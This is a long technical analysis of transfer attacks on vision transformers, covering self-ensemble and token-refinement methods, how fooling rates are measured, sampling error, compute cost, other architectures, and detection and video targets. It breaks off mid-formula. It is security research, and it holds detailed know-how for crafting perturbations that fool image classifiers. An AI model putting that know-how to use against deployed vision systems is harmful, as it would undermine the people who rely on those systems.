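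Naseer and colleagues did not report the linear-only, last-block-only or single-exit experiments, and no later study appears to have done so. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* tested the self-ensemble without refinement, on the grounds that fine-tuning on ImageNet would make the comparison unfair in both data access and computation. That choice is reasonable for ranking attacks, but it leaves the cause of refinement's gains untested.

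The original results allow a partial check because they list E and RE separately for convolutional and transformer targets. If refinement helps mainly by adding convolutions, its advantage should be larger on the convolutional targets. A similar advantage on both would count against that explanation, but it wouldn't show whether the advantage comes from the more accurate exits or the extra training.

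## What is a fair comparison with attacking the last class token alone?

The results for the plain attack, E and RE are all fooling rates. Researchers use that term, and the near-synonym "attack success rate", for at least three different quantities, so two papers can report rates several points apart just because they calculate them differently. Even within one paper, a higher rate is evidence that the self-ensemble is better only if the plain attack had the same resources.

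### Three rates from one experiment

Suppose a target model misclassifies 150 of 1,000 clean images. After the attack, it misclassifies 550, including 140 of the original 150. Of those 140, 80 keep the same wrong label and 60 get a different wrong one. The model now classifies the remaining 10 of the original 150 correctly, because a perturbation can accidentally push an image into the right class.

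| Measure | What counts as a success | Images | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Any wrong label after the attack | 550 of 1,000 | 55.0% |
| Success on initially correct images | Right before, wrong after | 410 of 850 | 48.2% |
| Label-change rate | Any change of label | 480 of 1,000 | 48.0% |

Of the 480 images whose predicted label changed, 410 went from right to wrong, 60 from one wrong label to another, and 10 from wrong to right. An attack that did nothing would score 15% on the first measure and zero on the other two.

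Naseer and colleagues define the fooling rate as the label-change rate. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the error rate, comparing the target's prediction on every adversarial image with the true label. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, to separate failures the attack caused from errors the detector already made. This separation matters most when comparing targets with different clean accuracy.

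Images that a model misclassifies without any attack can make up most of its error rate under attack. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the error rates for FGSM, iterative FGSM and MIM differ by up to 21 points against VGG-16. Against an adversarially trained model, they are 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%. The most likely explanation is that this model gets nearly 40% of the images wrong with no attack, and that none of the three attacks adds much.

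On the same images, the error rate and the label-change rate can differ by at most the clean error rate. Their difference, counted in images, is the number that keep their original wrong label minus the number that become correct, or 80 − 10 = 70 in the example. The limit holds because the model had already misclassified both groups before the attack.

### Which images, and how many

Naseer and colleagues chose 5,000 ImageNet images that ResNet50 and ViT-S both classified correctly. All three measures are therefore identical for ViT-S, which is also one of their targets. Other targets, such as ResNet152, may misclassify some of the images, but probably not many, since good ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify the same ones. The choice of measure should thus matter little for their main results.

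The selection makes the images easier than average, which probably lowers the fooling rates of all the attacks, though perhaps not equally for every target. As a check, Naseer and colleagues repeated the test on all 50,000 validation images, where models misclassify unaltered images much more often.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends a stricter rule of keeping only images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly. Mahmood and colleagues did this for each pair of models in 2021. However, each added model shrinks the test set and leaves images that are easier to classify.

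The number of images sets the sampling error. If an attack fools a share $p$ of $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which at a 50% fooling rate is about 0.7 percentage points for 5,000 images and 1.6 for 1,000. An approximate 95% interval is twice that in each direction, so a rate of 50% from 1,000 images could easily be 47% or 53%.

Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise than these figures suggest. Some photographs are easy to push over a boundary and others are hard, whichever attack is used. Such images don't affect the difference between the attacks, which depends only on the images where one succeeds and the other fails. If $b$ images fall only to the first attack and $c$ only to the second, the standard error of the difference is

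$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

Suppose two attacks are tested on the same 5,000 images, and the first fools the model on 2,600 of them and the second on 2,500. If 300 images work only for the first attack and 200 only for the second, the difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.45, which is clear evidence that the first attack is stronger. If the researchers had used a separate set of 5,000 images for each attack, the standard error would have been 1.0 and the same difference would have been borderline.

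The paired calculation needs results for each image, and papers usually print only percentages. Even without those results, large gaps still exceed sampling error. With 10 steps of PGD from DeiT-B, the plain attack fooled ResNet152 on 25.56% of images, and E fooled it on 32.84%. In the worst case, where no image fell to both attacks, the standard error of that 7.3-point gap would be only 1.1 points.

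None of this accounts for variation between surrogates. The 5,000 images are a sample, but DeiT-B is a single trained network, and a second copy trained from different random initial weights might give a somewhat different gap.

### What has to stay the same

E and the plain attack differ only in the loss, so an experimenter can hold everything else fixed: the optimiser, the number and size of the steps, the perturbation budget and the surrogate's weights. RE is harder to match because its modules have had extra training. A strict baseline for RE would let the plain attacker use the same data and training time to improve the surrogate in some other way, such as retraining it on another model's class probabilities.

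In the benchmark, Wang and colleagues run RE on a model that RE's developers had trained, while most of the other attacks on transformers use the benchmark's standard ViT as their surrogate. Those attacks fool that ViT on 95.3% to 100.0% of images because it is their own surrogate, but RE fools it on only 66.3%. RE's lower score reflects a different surrogate as well as a different attack.

Two papers that both list "ResNet-152" as a target may also have attacked networks with different weights. The popular software library torchvision has replaced its ResNet weights with versions trained using stronger data augmentation. The new versions are harder to fool, and Wang and colleagues recommend using them.

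Two attacks with the same ε can change the image by different amounts. The benchmark uses 10 steps of 1.6 gray levels with ε = 16, so a colour value reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. With seven steps up and three down, it ends 6.4 levels from its original value. An attack whose gradient keeps its sign from step to step therefore changes the image more, and might fool other models partly for that reason. Reporting the average change per pixel alongside the fooling rate would reveal this difference.

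The worry is greater at large budgets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack with ε = 16 may lower any model's accuracy just by damaging the image, without exploiting a weakness that the surrogate and the target share. Their main untargeted test uses ε = 4. They also run targeted attacks at ε = 16, because general damage rarely produces one particular wrong label. Nearly all the evidence on self-ensembles comes from untargeted attacks at ε = 16, so a gain there could come partly from better attack directions and partly from more damage to the image.

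Easy tests also make differences between attacks hard to see. Plain MIM from DeiT-T already fooled ViT-S on 96.44% of images, so a better attack could gain at most 3.56 points. In *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) recommend adding targeted attacks, smaller budgets and adversarially trained targets. In their tests, some attacks with nearly perfect success rates against ordinary models fell below 60% when the budget was halved to 8.

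In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing it. A real attacker would usually have to save a file, but several studies pass the optimiser's fractional colour values straight to the target. PNG only rounds each value to a whole number, which shifts it by at most half a gray level, or one thirty-second of a budget of 16. JPG does more harm, because its compression discards fine detail and can push values past ε. If E and the plain attack put different amounts of their perturbation into fine detail, compression could change the gap between them.

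### What the extra exits cost

Naseer and colleagues timed MIM on DeiT-B with an RTX 6000 graphics card. The plain attack took 9.32 minutes, E took 9.43 and RE took 15.88.

E adds almost no computation because the surrogate has to process the image anyway. Applying the linear layer to 11 more class tokens takes about 8.4 million multiplications per image. The network itself takes roughly 17 billion, since it applies most of its 86 million weights to each of 197 tokens. RE adds much more. If each module contains one 3×3 convolution, as the parameter counts suggest, the 12 modules add about 12.5 billion multiplications. That is close to three-quarters of the network's own total, in line with the measured 70% increase in time.

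For the same number of steps, E and the plain attack take almost the same time, while RE takes 1.7 times as long. In the 15.88 minutes RE needs for 10 steps, the plain attack could take about 17. RE's modules also need up to a day of training beforehand, but an attacker trains them only once, so the training time matters less the more images they attack.

Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, because many recent attacks compute the gradient on several altered copies of the image at every step. An attack that averages over 20 copies needs about 20 times as much computation as MIM, though both may be reported as using "10 iterations". They also advise comparing attacks within a category, because methods from different categories can often be combined. For instance, a self-ensemble with DIM changes both the surrogate and the input.

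Suya and colleagues go further and argue that comparing attacks at equal step counts is unfair, because an attacker cares about the success rate they can reach in the time available. They reran targeted attacks for 30 minutes per batch instead of a fixed number of steps. After 100 steps each, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with diverse inputs, was slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, another momentum attack. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, and it had the higher success rate when both ran for the same time.

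### Ten times the steps

The usual choice of 10 steps is mostly habit. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that later papers copied the number from the paper that introduced MIM, and that the best number of steps and the best step size vary from attack to attack. If 10 steps suited the self-ensemble but were too few for the plain attack, part of the reported gain would come from the choice of step count.

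More steps may not help the plain attack, since they can overfit the perturbation to the surrogate. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the transfer of iterative FGSM declined gradually between 1 and 10 steps. But Suya and colleagues found that MIDI-FGSM's success rate in a targeted test rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it long enough. Another attack peaked at around ten steps against an adversarially trained network even though its loss on the surrogate kept rising, so surrogate loss is a poor guide to when to stop.

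Naseer and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps as well as 10. Both sets of results use the same 5,000 images, the same budget of 16 and the same three versions of the attack, so it is reasonable to read them together. These are the fooling rates from DeiT-B to ResNet152, in per cent:

| PGD steps | Plain | E | RE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.56 | 32.84 | 49.10 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 60.8 |

The plain attack with 100 steps does about as well as E with 10. The difference is 0.36 points, or 18 images, which is well within sampling error. An attacker with roughly ten times the computing time could therefore have matched the published 10-step result for E without using any of the earlier exits.

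But E also improves with more steps. It leads by 7.3 points at 10 steps each and by 6.9 at 100, so slower progress alone doesn't explain why the plain attack trails. Results at only two step counts can't show whether either attack had stopped improving by 100 steps, and Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success levels off. If the step size differed between the 10-step and 100-step runs, that could also explain some of the change.

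Even when the plain attack runs for 100 steps and RE for only 10, RE leads by 15.9 points. If time is proportional to the number of steps, and PGD takes about as long per step as MIM, the plain attack had nearly six times as long to compute its perturbations. Extra steps can account for about a third of RE's original 23.5-point advantage on this target. It is unclear how much of the rest the plain attacker could have gained by spending a day of training on the surrogate.

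Between 10 and 100 steps, the plain attack's fooling rate rises on the convolutional targets but falls on the transformers ViT-S, T2T-ViT and TNT (which runs a small transformer inside each patch). For those three, the 10-step result is the stronger baseline, so a comparison at 100 steps alone would overstate the self-ensemble's advantage. An attacker who can't see the target's outputs can't tell which step count works best on it, and would have to choose one in advance, perhaps by testing on other models they can run themselves.

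The choice of optimiser matters more than the number of steps. In 10 steps, plain MIM from DeiT-B fooled ResNet152 on 44.66% of the same images. That is 11.5 points more than plain PGD with 100 steps, more than E with 100 steps of PGD, and only 4.4 points less than RE with 10 steps of PGD. Momentum adds almost nothing to the running time, so an attacker would have little reason to choose plain PGD, and the gains under MIM and DIM better measure how much the extra exits help.

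## How much did fooling rates rise in the original experiments?

Against ResNet152, attacks built on DeiT-B had a fooling rate about 24 to 26 percentage points higher with the full method than with the plain attack, whichever iterative optimiser was used. The split of that gain between the extra exits and the trained modules varied widely.

The main ImageNet experiments date from 2021 and 2022. Naseer and colleagues used DeiT-T, DeiT-S and DeiT-B as surrogates, with ε = 16 and 10 steps for the iterative attacks. They tested the images on nine targets, including four convolutional networks (ResNet152, Wide-ResNet-50-2, DenseNet201 and a ResNet-50 from the BiT family) and five transformers (ViT-L, ViT-S, TNT and two sizes of T2T-ViT). By 2026 the method, under the name SETR, was one of many in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, so these figures show what it added to the attacks of its own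 time.

### DeiT-B against ResNet152

These are the fooling rates in per cent, with the gains in percentage points:

| Optimiser | Plain | E | RE | Gain from the self-ensemble | Further gain from refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.56 | 32.84 | 49.10 | 7.28 | 16.26 |
| MIM | 44.66 | 54.30 | 70.18 | 9.64 | 15.88 |
| DIM | 59.14 | 78.36 | 84.92 | 19.22 | 6.56 |

All six gains are far larger than sampling error on 5,000 images. Even the smallest, 6.56 points, is 328 images.

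RE nearly doubles the fooling rate of plain PGD but multiplies that of DIM by only 1.4, even though DIM gains slightly more percentage points. PGD's larger ratio is therefore mostly due to its low fooling rate without RE.

Under PGD and MIM, refinement supplies more than 60% of the total gain. Under DIM, the self-ensemble supplies three-quarters of it, without any training. Refinement had fewer images left to fool under DIM, so its smaller share doesn't mean it works badly there. The self-ensemble with DIM already fools ResNet152 on 78.36% of the images, which leaves at most 21.64 points to gain.

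A fairer comparison is the share of images still unfooled that each addition then fools. Under PGD, for instance, the plain attack leaves 74.44% of the images unfooled, and adding E lowers that to 67.16%, a reduction of about a tenth.

| Reduction in unfooled images | PGD | MIM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| From plain to E | 10% | 17% | 47% |
| From E to RE | 24% | 35% | 30% |

On this measure, refinement does about as well with DIM as with the other two optimisers. The self-ensemble's effect varies more, removing a tenth of the remaining images with PGD and almost half with DIM. The random resizing and the extra exits therefore seem to work better together, though the experiments don't show why.

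Both tables show only what refinement adds to an attack that already uses all the exits, so the split of the gain between the exits and refinement could look different if refinement were added first.

The choice of optimiser still matters at least as much as the exits. Switching the plain attack from PGD to DIM adds 33.58 points, more than RE adds under any one optimiser. E with DIM reaches 78.36%, compared with 70.18% for RE with MIM, so an attacker who has DeiT-B would do better to combine the unrefined exits with DIM than to spend a day training modules and stay with MIM.

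### Small surrogates gain little from the extra exits

With DeiT-T under PGD, the self-ensemble raised the fooling rate on ResNet152 only from 23.98% to 24.58%, which is 30 more images out of 5,000. That gain would stand out from chance only if exactly one of the two attacks succeeded on fewer than about 230 images. Each attack succeeded on about 1,200 images, so there may well be more than 230 on which only one did.

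The same change raised the fooling rate by 7.28 points for DeiT-B, about twelve times the gain for DeiT-T. This is directly relevant to the puzzle that prompted the work, which was why a much larger transformer was hardly a better surrogate than a small one. On this target, DeiT-B's lead over DeiT-T grows from 1.58 points with the plain attack to 8.26 with E.

E leaves the surrogate's weights and features unchanged, so DeiT-B must already have contained something useful for fooling ResNet152 that the plain attack did not use. That favours the second explanation Naseer and colleagues considered, that the attack was weak, over the first, that the features were no use for transfer. The number of working exits doesn't obviously explain why the gains differ in size, since all three DeiTs have 12 blocks and the first six exits of each are almost always wrong.

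The abstract makes a stronger claim, that vision transformers' low transfer is due solely to suboptimal attack procedures. E changes only the procedure, and under PGD and MIM it accounts for less than 40% of the gain on ResNet152. The rest comes from modules that have had extra training and that alter the surrogate. Only the DIM result comes close to supporting the claim as worded.

### Cases with no gain, or a loss

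Refinement did not always help. With DIM from DeiT-T, the fooling rate on T2T-ViT-24 fell from 70.16% for the plain attack to 68.56% for RE. The drop of 80 images is borderline given the sampling error, but an attacker would have trained 12 modules without any gain on that target. The plain attack's rate was already high. It was as good as the 69.6% that refined DeiT-B reached on the same target with MIM, even though DeiT-T is the smallest DeiT and the plain attack uses only its last class token.

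E also lowered several of the fooling rates for Auto-Attack from DeiT-T. Auto-Attack is a standard set of four attacks that researchers use to test how robust a model is when the attacker has its weights. It tries the attacks in turn and moves on from an image once one of them succeeds. This is enough to test whether any perturbation within the budget breaks the attacked model, but it doesn't keep pushing the image further from the surrogate's boundary, where it might fool other models too. The drops are therefore weak evidence about transfer, though they fit the PGD result that the unrefined exits are an unreliable addition on the smallest surrogate.

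### Smaller budgets and other images

Naseer and colleagues report that their method also kept an advantage at budgets of 4 and 8, so its gains don't depend on perturbations large enough to degrade the picture. The advantage held on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images too.

Naseer and colleagues also report gains on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and Flowers, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. A DeiT needs a new head for either dataset, so the method does not depend on the 1,000-class ImageNet head. Exit accuracies on CIFAR-10 are not comparable with those on ImageNet, because random guessing is right 10% of the time with ten categories and 0.1% of the time with 1,000.

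### One refined model against three ordinary ones

The exits of one network share most of their blocks, so an obvious rival is an ensemble of separately trained networks. Naseer and colleagues attacked the three plain DeiTs together, using only the last class token of each. With MIM, the fooling rates in per cent were:

| Surrogate | ResNet152 | T2T-ViT-24 |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, plain | 45.56 | 48.44 |
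| DeiT-S, plain | 45.06 | 58.86 |
| DeiT-B, plain | 44.66 | 54.40 |
| All three, plain | 62.6 | 77.2 |
| DeiT-B alone, RE | 70.18 | 69.6 |

Refined DeiT-B's fooling rate is 7.6 points higher than the three-model ensemble's on ResNet152 and 7.6 points lower on T2T-ViT-24. Without refinement, E with MIM reaches only 54.30% on ResNet152, below the ensemble's rate there too. So the unrefined exits of one DeiT-B are no substitute for two more models, even smaller ones from the same family.

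The refined model is also heavier than the three DeiTs combined. DeiT-B with its 12 modules has about 157 million parameters, while the three DeiTs have about 113 million in total. Based on the number of weights, refined DeiT-B needs nearly 30 billion multiplications per image, compared with roughly 22 billion for the ensemble. The ensemble needs no extra training because all three models are public.

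The results on the two targets are consistent with refinement helping partly by adding convolutions. RE, which has convolutional modules, does better than the transformer-only ensemble on ResNet152 but worse on T2T-ViT-24. Compared with plain DeiT-B, RE also gains more on ResNet152 (25.5 points) than on T2T-ViT-24 (15.2). But those gains include the effect of self-ensembling, and two targets are too few to distinguish an effect of convolutions from the peculiarities of T2T-ViT-24.

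Adding surrogates did not always help. On ViT-S the three-model ensemble reached 87.4%, well below the 96.44% of plain DeiT-T alone and less than three points above plain DeiT-B. The models in an ensemble share one perturbation and one budget, so where DeiT-T's gradient would raise a colour value and the combined gradient of the other two would lower it, the attack follows the larger gradient. If DeiT-B often determines the direction, the ensemble will transfer to ViT-S much as DeiT-B does. A transfer attacker can't test on the target to find out that DeiT-T alone works better.

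Using DIM to attack all 36 exits of the three refined models together gave a fooling rate of 83.1% on ResNet152, again lower than the 84.92% from refined DeiT-B alone. The difference is about 90 images, more than sampling error would easily explain. The two smaller models supply 24 of the 36 exits and may have moved the perturbation away from more effective directions.

The ensemble of three DeiTs is a rather weak rival, since the models share an architecture and much of their training. Hwang and colleagues found that attacks transfer best between models of the same basic type, which suggests that replacing one DeiT with a convolutional network would have raised the rate on ResNet152. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measured how success on seven image classifiers, including Swin transformers and the convolutional ConvNeXt, changed with the number of surrogates. Success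 rose in a regular way as the ensemble grew, but with few surrogates it varied widely depending on which models were included. The DeiT comparison used only one set of three models, so a different set could easily have reversed the result on ResNet152.

### Repeated numbers in the baseline rows

The published tables also list two convolutional surrogates, VGG19 and MNASNet (a small network designed for phones). Their figures cannot all be right. VGG19 has identical fooling rates under FGSM and PGD on six of the nine targets, and VGG19 and MNASNet have identical rates under DIM on three targets.

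With 5,000 images, fooling rates change in steps of 0.02 percentage points, so two equally strong attacks might tie exactly on a given target once or twice in a hundred tries. Six ties out of nine are therefore not a coincidence, especially since a single-step attack and a ten-step attack would not normally be equally strong. The most likely cause is a copying error when the tables were put together.

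The gains from E and RE stand because the errors do not affect the DeiT rows. However, the errors weaken the comparison between DeiT-B and VGG19 as surrogates, which was part of the motivation for the work. Of the three iterative attacks, only MIM has baseline rows without repeats. With MIM, VGG19's fooling rate on ResNet152 is 2.3 points higher than plain DeiT-B's, but adding E without refinement puts DeiT-B ahead.

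## Does the method work on other architectures and other tasks?

To build an exit after a given block, the attacker needs a vector that summarises the image at that point and has the right length for the head. In a DeiT, the class token is such a vector after every block. Other networks may have no class token, add it late, or change the length of their tokens between blocks.

### Mixer-B: averages instead of class tokens

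MLP-Mixer, a 2021 design, has neither a class token nor self-attention. Its blocks exchange information between patches through feed-forward layers, and its head takes the average of the final patch tokens as input. An attacker can average the patch tokens after any block. Mixer-B's tokens have 768 numbers in every block, so Naseer and colleagues obtained an exit from each of its 12 blocks.

When MIM was used to craft attacks on Mixer-B, the fooling rate on ResNet152 rose from 32.66% for the plain attack to 49.82% for E and 55.30% for RE. Mixer-B has no class token or self-attention, so the self-ensemble doesn't depend on either.

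The untrained exits account for about three-quarters of Mixer-B's total gain, but less than two-fifths of DeiT-B's with the same optimiser. A plausible reason is that Mixer-B's exits already have direct access to the patch tokens, which a DeiT's exits get only through refinement. Mixer-B's early averages also contain information about the image, whereas a DeiT's class token starts out the same for every image. Mixer-B is still the weaker surrogate, since its rate with trained modules is only one point above the 54.30% that DeiT-B reaches without them.

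### CvT: a class token only in the last stage

In *CvT* (2021), Wu, Xiao and colleagues added convolutions to a vision transformer and divided it into three stages. Across the stages, the grid of tokens shrinks from 56×56 to 28×28 to 14×14, while each token grows from 64 to 192 to 384 numbers. The model adds the class token only in the last stage, where token length no longer changes.

Limiting exits to the last stage rules out few blocks, because that stage contains most of them. CvT-13 has 1, 2 and 10 blocks in its three stages and yields 10 exits. CvT-21 has 1, 4 and 16 blocks and yields 16. The patches have already exchanged information through three blocks in CvT-13 and five in CvT-21 when the class token enters, so the first exit uses patch features that have passed through more blocks than those at a DeiT's first exit.

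Even so, Naseer and colleagues found that self-ensembling the smaller model, CvT-T, improved transfer to ViT-L only slightly. The number of exits probably isn't the reason, because CvT-T has 10, close to a DeiT's 12. Having enough exits to run the attack doesn't guarantee that it will transfer better.

### ResNet50 and Swin: the width changes

ResNet50's classifier can be applied directly to the outputs of only the last three of its 16 units. The earlier outputs have fewer channels, so the attacker has to train a projection to widen them to 2,048. A single linear projection from 256 channels to 2,048 has 524,288 weights. Any gain from the earlier units therefore includes the effect of this extra training, and unlike with a DeiT, there is no untrained version to compare it with.

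Naseer and colleagues found a smaller gain for ResNet50 than for DeiT-S. The two networks have similar numbers of parameters (about 25 and 22 million) and need similar amounts of computation, but they differ in almost every other way. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether ResNet50's changing width caused the smaller gain.

Swin is a transformer with the same difficulty. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that starts with 4×4-pixel patches and, at the start of each later stage, merges each 2×2 group of neighbouring tokens into one token of twice the length. Swin-B has four stages of 2, 2, 18 and 2 blocks, with tokens of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 numbers. Its head takes the average of the patch tokens, as Mixer's does, but only the last two blocks produce tokens of the length it needs.

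| Surrogate | Blocks or units | Token length or channels | Exits that fit the head directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| Mixer-B | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| CvT-13 | 13 | 64 to 384 | 10 |
| CvT-21 | 21 | 64 to 384 | 16 |
| ResNet50 | 16 | 256 to 2,048 | 3 |
| Swin-B | 24 | 128 to 1,024 | 2 |

An attacker may be able to get around this for Swin-B without any training. The model already contains a trained layer that merges four tokens of 512 numbers into one of 1,024. The attacker could take the tokens after any of the 18 blocks in the third stage, pass them through that layer, average them and apply the head. Like an early exit in a DeiT, this assumes that the skipped blocks add nothing. It would raise the number of exits from 2 to 20, but the added exits might classify poorly.

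Naseer and colleagues report results for Swin only as a target, so those results don't test any such construction. They are evidence about whether perturbations made on other models fool Swin, but they don't show whether Swin would make a good surrogate.

### Are there enough class tokens?

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* tested the unrefined self-ensemble on four surrogates: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S-24 and Visformer-S. It argues that many vision transformers have too few class tokens for the method. Of the four, only ViT-B/16 has a class token at every block. The paper describes PiT-B and Visformer-S as having few class tokens or none, and CaiT-S-24 adds them only in its later layers.

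The experiment ran iterative FGSM for 10 steps at ε = 16 on 1,000 images that all the models classified correctly. The self-ensemble raised the average success rate from 26.2% to 32.2% across the eight transformer targets, but only from 14.2% to 15.0% across four normally trained convolutional targets. These averages cover all four surrogates, so they reflect how widely the method applies more than how well it works on a suitable model.

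The results for individual targets fit the objection less well. No model served as a target for its own perturbations, so the average for ViT-B/16 as a target comes only from the other three surrogates. It rose from 20.77% to 29.05%, even though none of those three has a class token throughout. The average for PiT-B as a target includes ViT-B/16 as a surrogate, yet it fell from 22.17% to 21.25%. Differences between the targets could explain some of this, but a shortage of class tokens is unlikely to be the full explanation.

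Mixer-B also shows that a network doesn't need class tokens if its head takes an average of the tokens as input. A stronger form of the objection is that a network that repeatedly changes the length of its token vectors has few intermediate blocks whose output fits the head, whether or not it has a class token.

### Detection and segmentation

An attacker may also want to disrupt a model that does something other than classify whole images. Naseer and colleagues tested perturbations from DeiT classifiers on DETR, an object detector that passes convolutional features through a transformer. A detector draws a box around each object and labels it, and average precision scores both on a scale from 0 to 100.

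DETR's precision was 38.5 on clean images. DIM, run on DeiT-B, lowered it to 19.9 with the plain attack and to 11.1 with RE, which adds the self-ensemble and refinement. Precision was therefore 44% lower under RE than under the plain attack. Both attacks had the same budget, though RE may have used more of it.

Detectors usually work on larger images than the 224×224 pixels that a DeiT expects. Naseer and colleagues therefore attacked large images in parts:

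1. Resize the image if necessary so that it divides into 224×224 tiles. An 896×896 image gives 16 tiles.
2. Run the surrogate on each clean tile and use its own prediction as the label to attack, since the tile has no ImageNet label.
3. Optimise a perturbation for each tile as if it were a separate photograph.
4. Put the altered tiles back together and give the whole image to the target.

Splitting the image into tiles keeps the surrogate at its training resolution. It also avoids shrinking the image and then enlarging the perturbation, which would blur the perturbation's fine detail. But the surrogate processes each tile without the rest of the scene. If a tile border cuts through a dog, DeiT-B may predict a different label for each half, and the attack then pushes each half away from its own label. DETR's precision still fell sharply, so the attack can work without a correct label for each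 object.

The result for segmentation was much weaker. The model tested was DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, whose internal features can separate objects from their background. Its segmentation score was 31.0 with RE and 32.0 without it. DINO is closer in design to a DeiT than DETR is, so similar architecture doesn't explain where RE helped. The difference in task might explain it, because DETR has to name objects, which is closer to what the attack disrupts, while DINO's segmentation doesn't use class scores. This is only a guess, since there was one model for each task.

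### From images to video

The later video work keeps the idea of getting more out of one frozen transformer but drops the intermediate exits. Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Using Dynamic Cues*, wanted to fool models that recognise actions in video, using perturbations made on image models. An image model sees one frame at a time and has learned nothing about motion, so they added a small trained part that supplies it:

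1. Take eight frames from a clip. A trained self-attention block turns them into eight vectors, called temporal prompts, one for each frame.
2. Choose one frame at random and cut it into patch tokens as usual.
3. Pass the prompts, the patch tokens, the ordinary class token and a new temporal class token through the frozen image model together.
4. After the last block, average the temporal class token and the prompts. A new head uses this average to predict the action.

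For DeiT-B, the trained parts have 7.7 million parameters. The attack then maximises

$$L = -\log p_{\text{action}} - \cos(c_n', c_n),$$

where $p_{\text{action}}$ is the probability of the correct action, and $c_n'$ and $c_n$ are the final image class tokens for the altered and clean frames. Raising $L$ makes the correct action less likely and also pushes the image class token away from its original direction. Both terms use tokens from after the last block, so **intermediate exits play no part in the attack**. The earlier blocks affect it only through the final tokens, as in the plain attack. The self-ensemble with refinement appears in the paper only as a baseline for attacks on image classifiers.

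The main video tests ran the iterative attacks for 20 steps at ε = 16. One target was TimeSformer, a video transformer, which correctly classified 75.6% of clean clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions. Its accuracy under DIM, in per cent, was:

| Surrogate | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 59.2 | 48.1 |
| DeiT-S | 57.5 | 42.8 |
| DeiT-B | 57.8 | 40.6 |
| DINO | 51.8 | 35.8 |
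| CLIP | 61.0 | 56.7 |

DeiT-B is barely a better surrogate than DeiT-T without prompts, but with them it lowers the accuracy by 7.5 points more than DeiT-T does. Similarly, against ResNet152 under PGD, the larger DeiT gained a clear lead only when the attack used more than the last class token. Using more frames also helped. With 32 prompts instead of eight, DeiT-B cut the accuracy to 23.1%.

However, the comparison favours the prompts in two ways. The attack without prompts uses only the cosine term, so it uses no action labels. The attack with prompts also benefits from training on the same dataset as the target.

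Another experiment removes both advantages. Naseer and colleagues trained the prompts for DINO on one video dataset, attacked models trained on another, and used only the cosine term. On UCF, a smaller action dataset, DIM reduced TimeSformer's accuracy from 90.6% to 63.2% using DINO with prompts trained on Kinetics-400, and to 64.9% using DINO without prompts. On HMDB, another action dataset, accuracy fell to 22.9% with the prompts and 23.1% without them. The tests used about 1,500 clips per dataset, so differences this small could be chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the target's training data and labels, and little from learning about motion in general.

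The prompts did not improve the attack on some targets. A network that recognises 3D objects from shaded views had an accuracy of 85.1% under DIM attacks generated on DeiT-B without prompts, and 86.3% with them.

### Back to still images, and CLIP

Photographs have no frames, so for image classifiers the 2023 paper used different image sizes instead of video frames. It trained prompts for the same image at 56, 96, 120 and 224 pixels across and attacked the adapted models as an ensemble. With DIM attacks crafted on DeiT-B, this method fooled ResNet152 90.88% of the time, compared with 84.92% for RE, and ViT-L 95.64% of the time, compared with 78.90%. The average gain was 5.7 points across four convolutional targets and 9.0 points across four transformers.

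These results show that DeiT-B can be a stronger surrogate without intermediate exits than it is with RE. The new attack also combines models adapted to several resolutions and adds the cosine term to the loss, so the results don't show that prompts themselves are better than exits. An attacker could in principle also apply the head to earlier blocks of the adapted models, which would test whether combining the two methods works better than using either alone.

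CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, was a much weaker surrogate. Perturbations made with CLIP, using prompts and DIM, fooled ResNet152 on 64.24% of images, although CLIP's image encoder has the same basic design as DeiT-B. Naseer and colleagues noticed text-like patterns in these perturbations and suggest that the patterns exploit a link to language that other image models lack. They support this with an average cosine similarity of 0.31 between CLIP's image features and its text features for the matching label, against 0.005 for DeiT-B's image features. This is weak evidence, because DeiT-B was never trained with CLIP's text encoder, so there was no reason to expect its features to align with the encoder's.

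The CLIP attack also used only the final tokens, so its poor transfer isn't evidence against a self-ensemble. CLIP's image encoder meets the width requirement because its tokens have 768 numbers in every block. An attacker could get a prediction from each block by passing that block's class token through the encoder's final layers and comparing the result with text descriptions of the classes.

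## How does it compare with later attacks on vision transformers?

In a broad benchmark from February 2026, several attacks that need only one ordinary vision transformer outperform RE, the self-ensemble with token refinement. They are better mainly at fooling other transformers. Against undefended convolutional networks, RE does about as well as most of them. But RE was run on a different surrogate from the others, so the benchmark can't show how much of their lead comes from the attacks themselves.

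Most of these later attacks target only the final prediction, as the plain attack does. Some change how the gradient propagates back from that prediction to the pixels, and others randomly alter the surrogate while the attack runs.

### What the rivals change

Two of the earliest rivals, Pay No Attention (PNA) and PatchOut, come from *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*. A self-attention layer computes its output as

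$$Z' = A V,$$

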